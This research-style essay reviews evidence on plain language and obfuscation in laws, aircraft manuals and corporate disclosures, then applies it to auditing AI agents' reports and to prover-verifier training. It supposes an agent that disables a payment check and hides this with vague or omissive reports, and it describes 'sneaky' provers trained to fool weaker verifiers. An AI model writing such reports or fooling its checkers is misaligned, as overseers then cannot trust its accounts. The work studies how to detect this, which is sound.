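The researchers favour the magic spell hypothesis, which holds that people use strange language to mark a text as having special force. In a pilot, people rhymed in 58.8 percent of their sentences when writing a magic spell, against 1.8 percent when describing an event involving one. In *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, Adams thinks it far more likely that the participants who wrote laws imitated the legal prose they had seen all their lives. Who is right hardly matters to the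 dispute over precision, since under both explanations people added the difficulty because the text was supposed to be a law.

This study matched content less closely than the contract experiments did. Participants worked from matched instructions, and the researchers describe the texts as having "plausibly equivalent conceptual complexity". They hand-coded each sentence for centre-embedding, but that coding cannot show whether the tour guides kept every condition of the law. Someone warning tourists about arson could sensibly drop an exception that a lawmaker would keep, so some of the gap between 54.6 and 25.7 percent may reflect differences in content. The researchers conclude that laws can become simpler without losing content, but their contract experiments are better evidence for that than this study.

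Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they may have picked up the same habit. A model asked to write an "official incident report" might use stiffer language than one asked to tell a colleague what happened. This is a guess, but a developer could easily test it by giving a model the same facts with each instruction.

### Did the mandates change anything?

In *So much for plain language*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson compared every law Congress passed from 1951 to 2009 with fiction, non-fiction, magazines and newspapers from the same years, about 225 million words in total. Federal laws contained more centre-embedded clauses, passive verbs, rare jargon and capitals than the other texts. These features had not meaningfully declined since the plain-language movement began, and some had become more common.

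The levels are approximate because a computer did the counting. Martínez and colleagues explain in their supplement that they counted a clause as centre-embedded if another word followed it before the end of the sentence. That rule seems to include sentences like "If the tenant pays late, the landlord may charge a fee," where the clause comes first and doesn't interrupt the main clause. The trend is more trustworthy than the levels because the same rule applied to every year.

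The jargon count has a similar weakness. The program searched for a more common synonym for each word in WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning. The researchers could not tell which sense of a word the drafter had intended, so they ran the search with its rarest sense, its most common sense and a random one. But a dictionary synonym may not be a legal equivalent. In contract law, "consideration" means what each side gives in return for the other's promise, and no everyday word means quite that.

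The study is weaker evidence that mandates fail than it first appears, because none of the three mandates covered how Congress writes statutes. Nixon's order applied to the Federal Register, and Carter's applied to regulations. The Plain Writing Act applies to federal agencies, and Congress passed it after the period the study covers. The study does show that plain language did not spread to lawmakers who were not required to use it.

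Readers may not understand a text any better after it is simplified. Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested this with an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, presented as research on sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents first saw one of six versions of the same privacy policy, ranging from one that followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to one that followed none. A control group saw a blank screen instead.

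Simplifying a privacy policy had little or no effect on how well respondents understood it, what rights they expected to have or how much they disclosed. The policy should have worried them, since it said that the researchers would sell their answers and give them to insurance companies. But *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*, from the University of Chicago Law School, reports that respondents were pleased with the policy and that people who had seen a blank screen were satisfied too.

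Ben-Shahar had already co-written a book arguing that mandatory disclosure fails. To guard against suspicion, he and Chilton circulated their predictions before they collected the data. This rules out an explanation invented to fit the results, but they could still have chosen a setting where disclosure was likely to fail.

Many respondents may have skipped the policy. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy that tests public policies, cites estimates that from less than 1 percent to about 20 percent of people open online terms and privacy policies. Unread text is a serious problem for notices to the public, including explanations of automated decisions, but less so for auditors, because reading is part of their job.

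Another experiment is harder to dismiss because many of its participants read the text closely. Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016), in *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, showed 1,441 Americans either vague or explicit excerpts from Facebook's and Google's policies on face recognition and email scanning. Both groups had the same view of what they had agreed to. Strahilevitz's explanation is that laypeople combine a text with what they already believe, and the participants already believed that the companies could do these things.

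An auditor who expects agents to leave safeguards alone could make a similar mistake by giving too little weight to a plain sentence that contradicts this expectation.

### Simplified Technical English

Legal vocabulary may look strange partly because of a sensible drafting practice. *Lexical Complexity in US Statutes* (Hashimoto, Brown and Marshall, 2025) found that federal statutes use rarer words than news articles, academic papers and television or film subtitles, but a less varied vocabulary. A drafter who repeats one term instead of switching between synonyms would produce this pattern. The repetition means readers don't have to wonder whether a new word refers to a new thing.

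Aircraft manuals combine the same practice with simple words and grammar. ASD-STE100, or Simplified Technical English, is the restricted English that Karpathy recommended for AI explanations. ASD, a European aerospace and defence trade association, owns the standard. The first version appeared in 1986, after airlines had asked for clearer manuals. Of those airlines, 80 percent came from countries where English was not the main language.

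The current issue, from January 2025, has 53 writing rules and a dictionary. The dictionary lists about 900 approved words and about 1,200 unapproved ones with suggested replacements. Writers use "start" instead of "begin", "commence" or "initiate". "Fall" means only to move down because of gravity, so a writer needs another verb for a drop in pressure.

Besides the approved words, writers using Simplified Technical English can add technical nouns and verbs from their own field, as long as they follow the rules for using them. This avoids a problem with Basic English, an earlier system with only 850 words. Jahchan and colleagues recall Flesch's complaint that Basic English would turn a bomber into "an air plane sending down hollow balls full of substance". In Simplified Technical English, "bomber" could be a technical noun.

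Version B of the payment report follows the same principle once the writer adds the one exact term, "reconciliation", for the payments engineer. Evidence from law and aviation suggests that a plain-language requirement should be strict about sentence structure and everyday words, but more lenient about technical terms that the auditor knows or can look up.

### Does Simplified Technical English help readers?

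The best support comes from *Simplified English for aircraft workcards*. In this 1996 experiment, Chervak and colleagues tested 175 working aircraft technicians on workcards, which set out the steps of a maintenance job. The 16 cards varied in difficulty, language and layout. Technicians understood the Simplified English cards significantly better than the ordinary ones. The benefit was largest for difficult cards and for non-native English speakers. Changing the layout had no effect.

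Jahchan and colleagues reviewed five experiments from the 1990s, including this one, and only two found a significant overall benefit. In both, the benefit came from the difficult cards. None of the five found that Simplified English saved a significant amount of time, and in one, people took longer to respond with the simplified version of an easy card.

Two of the experiments that tested only non-native speakers found no significant benefit, even though these readers should have the most to gain. One of them, Stewart's *Effect of AECMA simplified English on the comprehension of aircraft maintenance procedures* (1998), tested 41 electronics students from 21 countries. Scores tended to be higher with the simplified version, and weaker readers seemed to gain more from it. With only about 20 people reading each version, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

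The experiments suggest that a restricted language helps most with long, difficult texts and rarely does harm elsewhere. If so, a plain-language requirement would be most useful for an agent's report on several hours of work and would make little difference to a two-line answer. But the experiments tested whether technicians could understand instructions and find information in them, and the technicians had good reason to trust those instructions. An auditor also has to notice when a clear statement is false, which the experiments did not test.

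Shortening a message too far can make it harder to understand. Jahchan and colleagues describe a 1976 NASA experiment by Carol Simpson, in which pilots heard spoken warnings either as two words, such as "fuel low", or as a full sentence, such as "The fuel pressure is low". The sentences took longer to play, but pilots responded to them about one second sooner, and the key words were about 20 percent more intelligible. In this example the sentence also contains more information, because "fuel low" could mean that the tank is nearly empty instead of that the fuel pressure is low.

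## Do people with something to hide write less plainly?

Researchers wrote or adapted the texts in the contract and aircraft experiments, and they had no reason to confuse anyone. An AI agent that has switched off a payment check might have a reason to confuse its readers, and so might a company manager after a bad year. Managers know far more about their company than investors do, and their pay and reputation often depend on its share price. American law requires listed companies to file a long written report every year, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of reports with how the companies were doing and what happened to them next.

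### Annual reports in bad years

Feng Li (2008) found that companies with lower earnings published annual reports that were longer and scored as harder to read on the Fog index. Among profitable companies, those with more readable reports were more likely to stay as profitable in later years.

To explain why managers might write obscurely, Li relies on the incomplete revelation hypothesis of Robert Bloomfield, another accounting researcher. It holds that if a fact takes a lot of effort to extract from a report, fewer investors will act on it, so the share price will reflect it late or only in part. Li therefore expected managers to gain little by obscuring this year's loss, which the accounts show anyway, and more by obscuring what comes next. Suppose a company made a profit only because it sold its headquarters. The accounts show the profit, but a reader may have to work through the text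 to learn that the company can't repeat it.

The effect on readability is real but tiny. A 2006 draft of the study, *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, covers 55,719 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2004. Their average Fog score was 19.4, compared with 15.2 for Wall Street Journal editorials. After adjusting for differences such as company size, age, industry and recent mergers, Li found that reports from loss-making companies scored only 0.16 points higher than reports from profitable ones. Adding less than half a word to the average sentence would have the same effect. The gap in length was larger, at about 20 percent. Earnings explained almost none of the variation in Fog scores, so an investor could not have used a high score to pick out the companies with bad news.

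Bad years may also be harder to describe. A company that has lost money may need to explain a restructuring or an impairment, which is a cut in the recorded value of something it owns, and both words raise the Fog score. Li acknowledged that the design made it difficult to tell deliberate obfuscation from a simple association, and Bloomfield (2008) weighed several other explanations in a discussion of the study. The link between earnings and Fog was about nine times as strong in the section where managers discuss the results as in the notes to the accounts. That fits deliberate obfuscation, because managers have more freedom in the discussion section, but that section is also where they have to explain what went wrong.

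Another problem is that the Fog index works poorly on financial documents, as Loughran and McDonald (2014) concluded in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures*. The index counts "company" as a complex word because it has three syllables, but no investor finds the word difficult.

### Separating obfuscation from information

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to measure how much of the complexity in managers' language comes from technical detail and how much from obfuscation. They expected the two to have opposite effects on information asymmetry, the gap between what some people in a market know and what others know. Technical detail should narrow the gap because it tells investors more about the business, while obfuscation should widen it because fewer investors can work out what the manager means. These effects may cancel out in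 a study that measures only total complexity.

To separate them, the researchers needed to estimate how complex an honest manager's language would be. For this they used earnings calls, which are companies' quarterly telephone conferences. Managers read out a prepared presentation and then answer questions from analysts, who study companies for banks and investment firms. Analysts discuss the same business on the same call, but they want to get information from the manager and have little reason to obscure anything.

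The method has three steps:

1. Calculate a Fog score for the manager's language and another for the analysts' language.
2. Use regression to predict the manager's score from the analysts' score and from measures of how complicated the business is.
3. Count the predicted part as information and the remainder as obfuscation.

As a formula, this is roughly:

Manager's Fog = *a* + *b* × analysts' Fog + effects of business complexity + remainder

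If the regression predicts a score of 16 for a manager who scores 18, the method counts the extra two points as obfuscation. It counts none for another manager who scores 18 if the business and the analysts' questions are so technical that the regression predicts 18.

The study covered 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011, according to Arnold's (2018) summary for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The researchers estimated information asymmetry from how hard it was to trade a company's shares without moving their price, since traders are wary of dealing with someone who may know more than they do. The table shows how this estimate varied with each kind of complexity.

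| Kind of complexity | In the prepared presentation | In answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Wider information gap | Narrower information gap |
| Information part | Narrower information gap | Narrower information gap |
| Obfuscation part | Wider information gap | Wider information gap |

The last two rows show that both obfuscation and informative detail occur in scripts and in live answers. The first row alone would suggest that complexity is bad in a script and good in a live answer. According to Arnold, obfuscation was associated with a fall of up to 12 percent in how easily the shares traded. Managers of struggling companies generally used both obfuscation and informative detail, so even in the most suspicious cases, some of the complexity helped investors.

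The remainder in the regression is an imperfect measure of intent because it includes any complexity that the analysts and the business don't account for. A manager who is just a poor speaker will therefore seem to be hiding something. An analyst may also repeat a manager's jargon in a question, which would make obfuscation look like information. *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures* argues that such mixing would pull the two estimates towards each other. Since they still had opposite signs, the mixing was probably mild. The results also held up in placebo tests, one of which swapped in the language from another company's call.

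A more important limit for an auditor is that the method detects hiding only when it makes the language more complex. Version C of the payment report, which leaves out the switched-off check, scored 2.8 on the Fog index. That is far below any score the regression would predict for a change to a payment system, so the method's estimate of obfuscation would be negative.

### Do readers notice?

If readers can recognise obfuscation, a writer gains less from it. Bushee and Huang's 2024 working paper, *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, separates obfuscation from informative complexity in the same way for almost 30,000 later calls, from 2006 to 2016. More obfuscation on a call predicted weaker earnings growth over the next year, while more informative complexity predicted stronger growth. Both patterns were generally stronger at companies that had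 probably made their results look better than they were, such as those whose profit had only just reached a target.

Analysts read both signals correctly, lowering their forecasts after obfuscation and raising them after informative complexity. Share prices fell around calls with more obfuscation and did not fall further later, so investors as a group do not seem to have reacted late. But prices did not respond to informative complexity until after the calls, when the first analysts' reports came out. Bushee and Huang suggest that analysts have an advantage because they ask the questions and can tell at once whether a manager is trying to answer.

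The analysts recognised obfuscation but did not know what it was hiding. Their forecasts were less accurate after calls with more obfuscation, and they disagreed more with each other. Similarly, an auditor who finds a report evasive may have good reason to distrust the agent but no idea that a payment check is off.

An experiment with 203 people, described by the American Accounting Association (2017), suggests that investors rely more on outside sources when a company's own report is hard to read, and may rely on them too little when it is easy to read. A University of Alabama dissertation, *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, found that companies with complex disclosures had a better information environment over the long term than companies with simpler ones.

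Companies with very good news also write complex prose, according to Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*. They sorted company announcements from 1994 to 2019 into ten groups by share price reaction, a measure of how good the news was. Complexity was highest for the best and worst news and lowest in between, although the averages differed by only a fraction of a Fog point. A test for a straight-line relationship, like Li's, would miss this pattern.

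Aghamolla and Smith explain the pattern with a mathematical model. A manager must disclose some news and chooses between a simple statement, a detailed technical one, and a technical-sounding one that contains little. Everyone understands the simple statement, but only expert investors can understand the detailed one or tell it from the empty one. Managers with excellent news choose the detailed statement because they want the experts to see how good the news is. Managers with terrible news choose the empty one because other investors can't tell it from a detailed one. Managers with middling news choose the simple statement so that nobody mistakes them for the managers who are hiding something.

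In this model, managers can use technical writing to hide things because honest managers write technically too. Requiring every manager to use the simple statement would prevent this, but it would also stop managers with excellent news from giving experts the details. The model also predicts more complex disclosure when fewer readers are experts, because the empty statement then fools more readers. If that holds for AI reports, writers have the most reason to avoid plain language when their auditors have the least expertise and so need it most.

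### Experiments on the writers

Company records can't show what a manager intended, so Asay, Libby and Rennekamp (2018) ran an experiment with experienced managers. In *Firm performance, reporting goals, and language choices in narrative disclosures*, they varied the company's performance and the managers' reporting goals.

The managers' reports of bad news were less readable than their reports of good news, but only when they had a stronger motive to make themselves look good. The gap arose mainly because these managers put more effort into writing good news clearly. There was less sign that they deliberately made bad news obscure.

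The difference Li found between good and bad years may therefore exist partly because managers with good news write unusually well, while those with bad news write in the ordinary way. If so, a difficult report is weak evidence of hiding. It is more informative when an agent describes its successes in short, direct sentences and its failures in abstract nouns. An auditor could look for that contrast within a single report without knowing how complex the report should be overall.

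Asay and colleagues found that, when reporting poor performance, the managers also wrote more about the future, gave more causal explanations, and used more passive verbs and fewer personal pronouns. Version A of the payment report is also passive and impersonal. A plain-language requirement that includes the active voice would at least make the agent say that it acted.

A laboratory game gives stronger evidence of deliberate obfuscation. In Jin, Luca and Martin's *Complex Disclosure* (2022), a sender had to report private information truthfully to a receiver, but could choose how complex to make the report.

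In theory, senders should gain nothing from the freedom to make a report complex. A receiver who sees a complex report should assume that the sender has bad news, since a sender with good news would have made it easy to see. Senders with fairly good news would then report simply to avoid suspicion, which makes the remaining complex reports look even worse. The reasoning repeats until everyone except the senders with the worst news gains from reporting simply.

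Senders instead chose complex reports more than half the time, and this benefited them because receivers made systematic mistakes in judging those reports. Every report was true, and the researchers designed the complexity to add no meaning. The experiment shows that complexity alone can mislead readers, even when they have good reason to be suspicious, but it provides no evidence about how often complexity is useful in practice.

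### What the plain English rule changed

In January 1998, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a plain-English rule for the prospectus, the document that describes a company to people who might buy its shares or bonds. The SEC's *Plain English Disclosure* (1998) applies to the cover page, the summary and the section on risks. In these parts, companies must use short sentences, everyday words, the active voice, and tables or bullet points where possible, and must avoid legal jargon and double negatives. The Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that SEC staff would review drafts and return any that were unclear.

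McClane (*Regulating Substance Through Form*, 2018) studied how the SEC's plain-language requirements affected 2,255 prospectuses from companies selling shares to the public for the first time. A computer program scored each prospectus's style by counting the features the SEC had asked for or warned against.

The SEC also wanted less boilerplate, meaning generic text that companies copy from each other. McClane measured this separately by comparing how often each word appears in two texts, on a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical counts. Two seven-word sentences that differ by one word score 0.86 if neither repeats a word. McClane then adjusted the scores so that harmless framing phrases, such as "Our net operating profits last year were", would not count against a company. A sentence saying only that the company "is subject to risks from its competitors" still counted, because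 it could appear in almost any prospectus.

Both measures improved at first. Style scores rose steeply after the SEC announced the rule, even in sections that it did not cover. They peaked in mid-2000 and then drifted down. Scores for the managers' discussion of results ended well below their level before the rule. Only the section on how the company would spend the money kept its gains. Boilerplate fell until 2003 and then climbed again. The average prospectus kept growing, from just under 40,000 words in 1996 to just over 100,000 in 2010.

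Other studies found a similar response. In Li's draft, the Fog scores of annual reports fall after 1999 and rise sharply after 2002. Loughran and McDonald's *Regulation and financial disclosure* (2014) concluded from filings between 1994 and 2009 that the rule had substantially changed how managers wrote. The rule did not cover annual reports, but the SEC had encouraged plain English in them too. Companies were more likely to improve the style of these reports shortly before selling new shares, which suggests that they wrote more plainly when they needed investors' money.

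None of this work can fully separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time. The dot-com boom ended in 2000, and different kinds of companies went public afterwards. McClane adjusted for industry and for how much money each company raised, but that may not capture every difference. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several corporate scandals, also required companies to disclose much more. McClane suggests that cautious lawyers met the new requirements by copying wording that other law firms and the SEC had already accepted.

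Something similar may explain why an SEC campaign against boilerplate backfired. In 2003, the SEC issued several warnings about boilerplate in the managers' discussion of results. Boilerplate then rose more in that section than in the others, at least when McClane compared successive deals by the same banks or the same banks' lawyers. McClane thinks companies expected closer scrutiny there and chose wording they thought was safe. An AI agent that learns which phrases its auditors accept could respond to scrutiny the same way, by writing "I completed the appropriate tests" in every report.

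The reason the style scores faded is less clear. Companies risked little by ignoring the rule, since its main penalty was the chance of more comments from SEC staff. But they also had little to gain, because McClane found no sign that plain writing raised legal fees or slowed deals. The SEC and the lawyers may have stopped focusing on the rule.

McClane also tested whether plainer prospectuses told investors more. The tests used three indirect signs that investors had lacked information:

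- The share price jumped on the first day of trading, which suggests that the first investors had demanded a discount for uncertainty.
- The company and its banks had to change the offer price after talking to investors.
- Shareholders sued over the offering within a year.

The style score had no significant relationship with any of the three outcomes, but boilerplate did. Companies with more boilerplate in their section on risks had bigger first-day price jumps, were more likely to raise their offer price, and were more likely to face a lawsuit. More boilerplate in the description of the business, however, was associated with fewer lawsuits. McClane adjusted for several signs of company quality but does not claim that boilerplate caused the problems, since weaker companies may both copy more text and worry investors more.

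The difference between these two measures is more useful to an auditor than either measure alone. Short sentences and everyday words had no detectable effect on what investors knew, while generic content was associated with signs that they knew less. Version C of the payment report would get an excellent style score, even though it is generic enough for an agent to paste into the report on almost any job.

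Replacing generic text may also produce information that nobody had before. McClane points out that lawyers tailoring a standard warning to a client may have to find out how likely the risk is and what the client has done about it. Similarly, an agent that must list the tests it ran, instead of writing that it "tested" the change, may discover that it skipped one.

### From managers to models

The evidence from companies depends on managers' obvious desire for investors to think well of the company. An AI system may have no such motive. If difficult writing is a by-product of training, as Clark and colleagues suspect, the system's reports would be dense whether they described success or failure. A system rewarded for convincing its auditors would be more like the managers in Asay and colleagues' experiment, who wrote good and bad news differently only when they had a stronger motive to look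 good. A developer could test for this by comparing how the same model writes about jobs that went well and jobs that went badly.

Managers learn which wording works from a few earnings calls and one annual report a year, while a model can get feedback on a vast number of answers during training. If auditors' approval is part of the reward, and a certain kind of vague sentence keeps them from noticing errors, training will make such sentences more common without anyone planning it. Every copy of the model would then have the same habit, whereas companies vary in how much they obscure.

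Penalties could work better for AI than they did for prospectuses. A program can check every report before an auditor sees it, and can keep doing so long after the two years in which the SEC may have lost interest. Deciding what to check is harder. Style is easy to score automatically, but McClane's style score did not predict how well informed investors were. A check for generic wording is more promising. It could compare an agent's report with the same agent's reports on unrelated jobs and send back any sentence that would fit them all.

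An auditor is also unlikely to have the help that investors get. Dozens of analysts may follow a large company, question its managers live and publish their conclusions, which investors can learn from. An AI agent's report may have only one reader. That reader is more like the receiver in Jin and colleagues' game than an analyst, except that the agent can also leave things out.

Software can supply some of the missing expertise. McClane predicted that the style of disclosures would matter less once machines could condense them for any reader, as language models now can. But a model condensing Version C can't recover the fact that a check was switched off unless it also has the record of what the agent did. With that record, it could also do the analysts' job in Bushee and colleagues' method by writing its own account of the task to compare with the agent's. This second model would need to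 have no stake in the result. It should preferably also come from a different developer, because two models with the same training may share writing habits that the comparison would miss.

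## What happens when a model is trained to be checked by a weaker reader?

Besides using a second model to compare finished reports, a developer can use its judgement as a training reward, so that the first model learns to write explanations that a weaker reader judges correctly. The main method is the prover-verifier game. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a weaker model, the verifier, stands in for the auditor and decides whether to accept them.

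### Where the game comes from

The idea comes from interactive proofs, a topic in theoretical computer science. A powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trustworthy but limited verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can't establish this alone, but it can check certain kinds of evidence. For example, finding a way through a huge maze may take hours, but anyone can check a route that someone else has drawn.

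The terms completeness and soundness come from this theory. A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the correct answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a verifier that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound.

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used neural networks as both the prover and the verifier, which learn by playing a game with each other. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting the verifier to answer yes, even when the correct answer was no. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

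The order of play mattered a great deal. Suppose the prover settles on a way of writing first and the verifier then adapts to it. The prover's penalty on each question is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the verifier gives to yes. If the prover's messages are informative, the verifier might give 99 percent when the answer is yes and 1 percent when it is no. If half the answers are yes, the average penalty is (0.01 + 4.61) ÷ 2, or 2.31. If the messages are useless, the verifier can only give 50 percent every time, and the penalty is 0.69. The prover therefore does better by sending useless messages, a failure that Anil and colleagues call "flood-the-zone".

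If the verifier commits first, it can choose to accept only evidence it can check. Vague messages then fail, so the prover supplies good evidence whenever there is some. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier also commits before seeing the problem, the game's stable outcomes are exactly the complete and sound ones. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, later showed that this result depends on restricting the players' strategies. Still, the reasoning suggests that auditors should decide what counts as adequate evidence before the reports arrive.

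The first experiments were tiny. In one, the verifier had to identify the colour of a plus sign in a picture of 100 red and blue squares, but it could look at only part of the picture. The prover told it where to look. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept adjusting the prover's messages to fool it, but they almost never succeeded. Messages adjusted in this way could always fool a second verifier, which had trained with a prover that only helped.

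### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI extended the game from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Their prover had to solve grade-school maths problems and justify its answers. A line in the prompt assigned it either a helpful role, in which it had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, or a sneaky role, in which it had to write incorrect solutions that the verifier would accept.

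To write their versions of completeness and soundness in symbols, let π(*x*) be the prover's solution to a problem *x*. Let correct(*x*, *z*) be 1 if solution *z* has the right final answer and 0 if it doesn't, and let *v*(*x*, *z*) be the verifier's verdict, from 0 for reject to 1 for accept.

- **Completeness:** for every problem *x*, correct(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1 and *v*(*x*, π(*x*)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every problem *x* and every prover π′ from the same model family, if correct(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0, then *v*(*x*, π′(*x*)) = 0.

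The prover's reward, *r*(*v*, *q*), depends on the verdict *v* and on whether the solution fits the assigned role (*q* = 1) or not (*q* = 0). A correct solution fits the helpful role and an incorrect one fits the sneaky role. The theory puts two conditions on the reward:

- Any solution that fits its role earns more than any solution that doesn't.
- Of two solutions that fit their role, the more convincing one earns more.

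One round of training goes like this:

1. The researchers collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct and half incorrect.
2. They train a fresh verifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem. It learns to give the correct one the higher score, by maximising ln σ(*V*<sub>correct</sub> − *V*<sub>incorrect</sub>), where *V* is the score and σ turns the difference into a probability.
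3. They freeze the verifier and train a fresh prover against it by reinforcement learning, assigning a role at random for each problem.
4. They stop when the sneaky solutions have become as convincing as the helpful ones, and add the new solutions to the next verifier's training data.

Nothing else carries over between rounds. The next verifier has seen the old tricks, so the next sneaky prover has to find new ones.

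The reward that worked best in practice broke the first condition. For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions, and the researchers subtracted the batch's average score from each one. A solution at or below the average got −1 whether or not it was correct. A solution above the average gained its adjusted score if it fitted the role and lost that amount if it didn't. Here is how the same invented batch would fare in each role:

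| Solution | Correct? | Score above average | Helpful reward | Sneaky reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | +2.5 | −2.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | Yes | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | Yes | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | No | −2.5 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the correct Solution 3 does no better than the incorrect Solution 4, because a correct answer gets no extra credit if the verifier can't follow it. Solution 1, which is wrong and persuasive, does worst.

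Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that did put the role first. The sneaky prover quickly learned to write wrong answers but was slower to make them convincing, and the two roles developed different styles. A verifier can then do well by recognising the style without checking the maths. To measure the difference in style, the researchers trained a very small model to predict which role had written a solution. With the reward in the table, the model's accuracy was almost perfect by the end of the first round but close to chance by the last.

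### What human readers could judge

The main human study used 75 contractors, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They could not use a calculator or scratch paper, and were told they might not have time to read everything. Kirchner and colleagues dropped four people who did no better than chance, and collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so accepting every solution would have scored about 50 percent.

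For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. It became much better at maths, but its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and later they became mostly unintelligible. The contractors became slower at judging them and made nearly twice as many errors, according to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024). Their accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not reliably solve, where an auditor matters most.

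This supports Clark and colleagues' suspicion that difficult AI writing is a by-product of training. This prover wasn't rewarded for hiding anything, but it wasn't rewarded for clarity either, and its output stopped being clear.

With the prover-verifier game, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the last round they did about as well as they had with the original model, which had learned from human-written solutions. The game therefore kept the solutions from becoming harder to judge as the model improved at maths, but it did not make them easier to judge than the original model's.

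The incorrect solutions in this study were the helpful prover's honest mistakes. The evidence on deliberate deception is weaker because it comes from an earlier pilot with ten people, who had one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell over the rounds. But they judged the rounds in order over a month, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that learning or fatigue affected the results. Fatigue could explain the fall, but learning should have raised accuracy.

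Other signs also suggest that the sneaky solutions became harder to catch. When GPT-4 rated them piece by piece, the average piece became sounder over the rounds while the worst piece stayed bad, because the flaws were now confined to a single spot. For example, one late sneaky solution works out the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. It divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons when three would be enough. The rest of the solution follows correctly from that wrong number.

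This solution is plainly written and its one false step is visible, but a contractor with 45 seconds and no calculator could still miss it. The helpful prover would write in much the same style, so a readability formula could not distinguish its solution from this one.

The helpful and sneaky provers were also the same model with different prompts. A developer who released the helpful prover would therefore be releasing a model extensively trained to fool readers. Training two separate models would avoid this but would still produce a deceptive one. Hammond and Adam-Day are similarly concerned that the whole approach could produce models that manipulate people, because it depends on training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

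### How weak should the verifier be?

Kirchner and colleagues varied the verifier's size, measured by the compute used in its initial training. Results were similar for verifiers with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. The helpful prover improved, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find a convincing trick.

Larger verifiers within this range were harder to fool. The researchers trained new sneaky provers to attack the finished verifiers. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted every attack after the first round of training. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's compute, two of the three types of attack kept succeeding until four rounds after the first.

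When the verifier had only a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. One problem was to find the age of Shawna's father, given that Aliya is three, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and the father is five times as old as Shawna. The prover filled its solution with sentences about introducing "useful notations" and "useful naming conventions", and then answered 385 dollars. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak may be unable to check solutions at all. If so, the prover can learn only to write solutions that the verifier scores highly, whether or not they are correct.

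When the verifier was the same size as the prover, the prover got good at maths, but its solutions were hard to check, and the verifier did not become more robust over the rounds. This may be because a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very like itself. This is another argument for having a different developer supply the model that checks an agent's reports.

These limits are less certain than they look because the researchers tuned one important setting for the smallest verifier that worked and reused that value for the other sizes. They could not rule out that the failed sizes would have worked with better settings.

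### The legibility tax

The legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model loses when it is trained to be easy to check, was large in this experiment. According to OpenAI, the game produced half the improvement of training for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60 percent for the game and 80 percent for training for correctness alone.

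Several parts of the set-up could have contributed to the tax. The reward treats a correct solution like an incorrect one if the verifier doubts it, so the prover may give up methods that work but are hard to follow. The helpful prover's accuracy also fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. Finally, the prover had to solve the problem in the same text it used to convince the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues think this last constraint may have made their estimate too pessimistic, and they suggest having a second model turn the working into a justification.

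The tax might also be larger on other tasks. The experiment used one dataset of easy problems with fairly standard solutions that a reader can follow without specialist knowledge, so the prover had little to lose by spelling everything out. An agent explaining a security flaw might lose much more.

A bigger obstacle for auditing is that Kirchner and colleagues needed a known correct answer to every problem, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover. A developer rarely has one for an agent's report on several hours of work. The researchers hope that training on problems with known answers will carry over to problems without them, but they did not test this.

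### Splitting the solver from the translator

Kim and Lee tried the second-model idea. They trained a solver for correctness alone, froze it, and then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. Zhu and colleagues study a rewriting step that uses a prompt instead of training.

The split required a new definition of completeness. Under Kirchner and colleagues' definition, the prover must always be right, so one wrong answer makes it incomplete even if its explanations are excellent. Kim and Lee require only that the verifier accept correct solutions. The translator also has two roles. In the faithful role, it has to keep the solver's answer and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role, it is given the true answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

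They used small, older models: Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator, and Qwen2 with 1.5 billion as verifier. These were the accuracies on 1,024 grade-school maths problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | 57.0% |
| Solver plus translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

Translation lowered accuracy by only about one problem, but the translator's prompt contains the solver's final answer and tells the translator to end with it. Copying that answer preserves accuracy however good or bad the explanation is.

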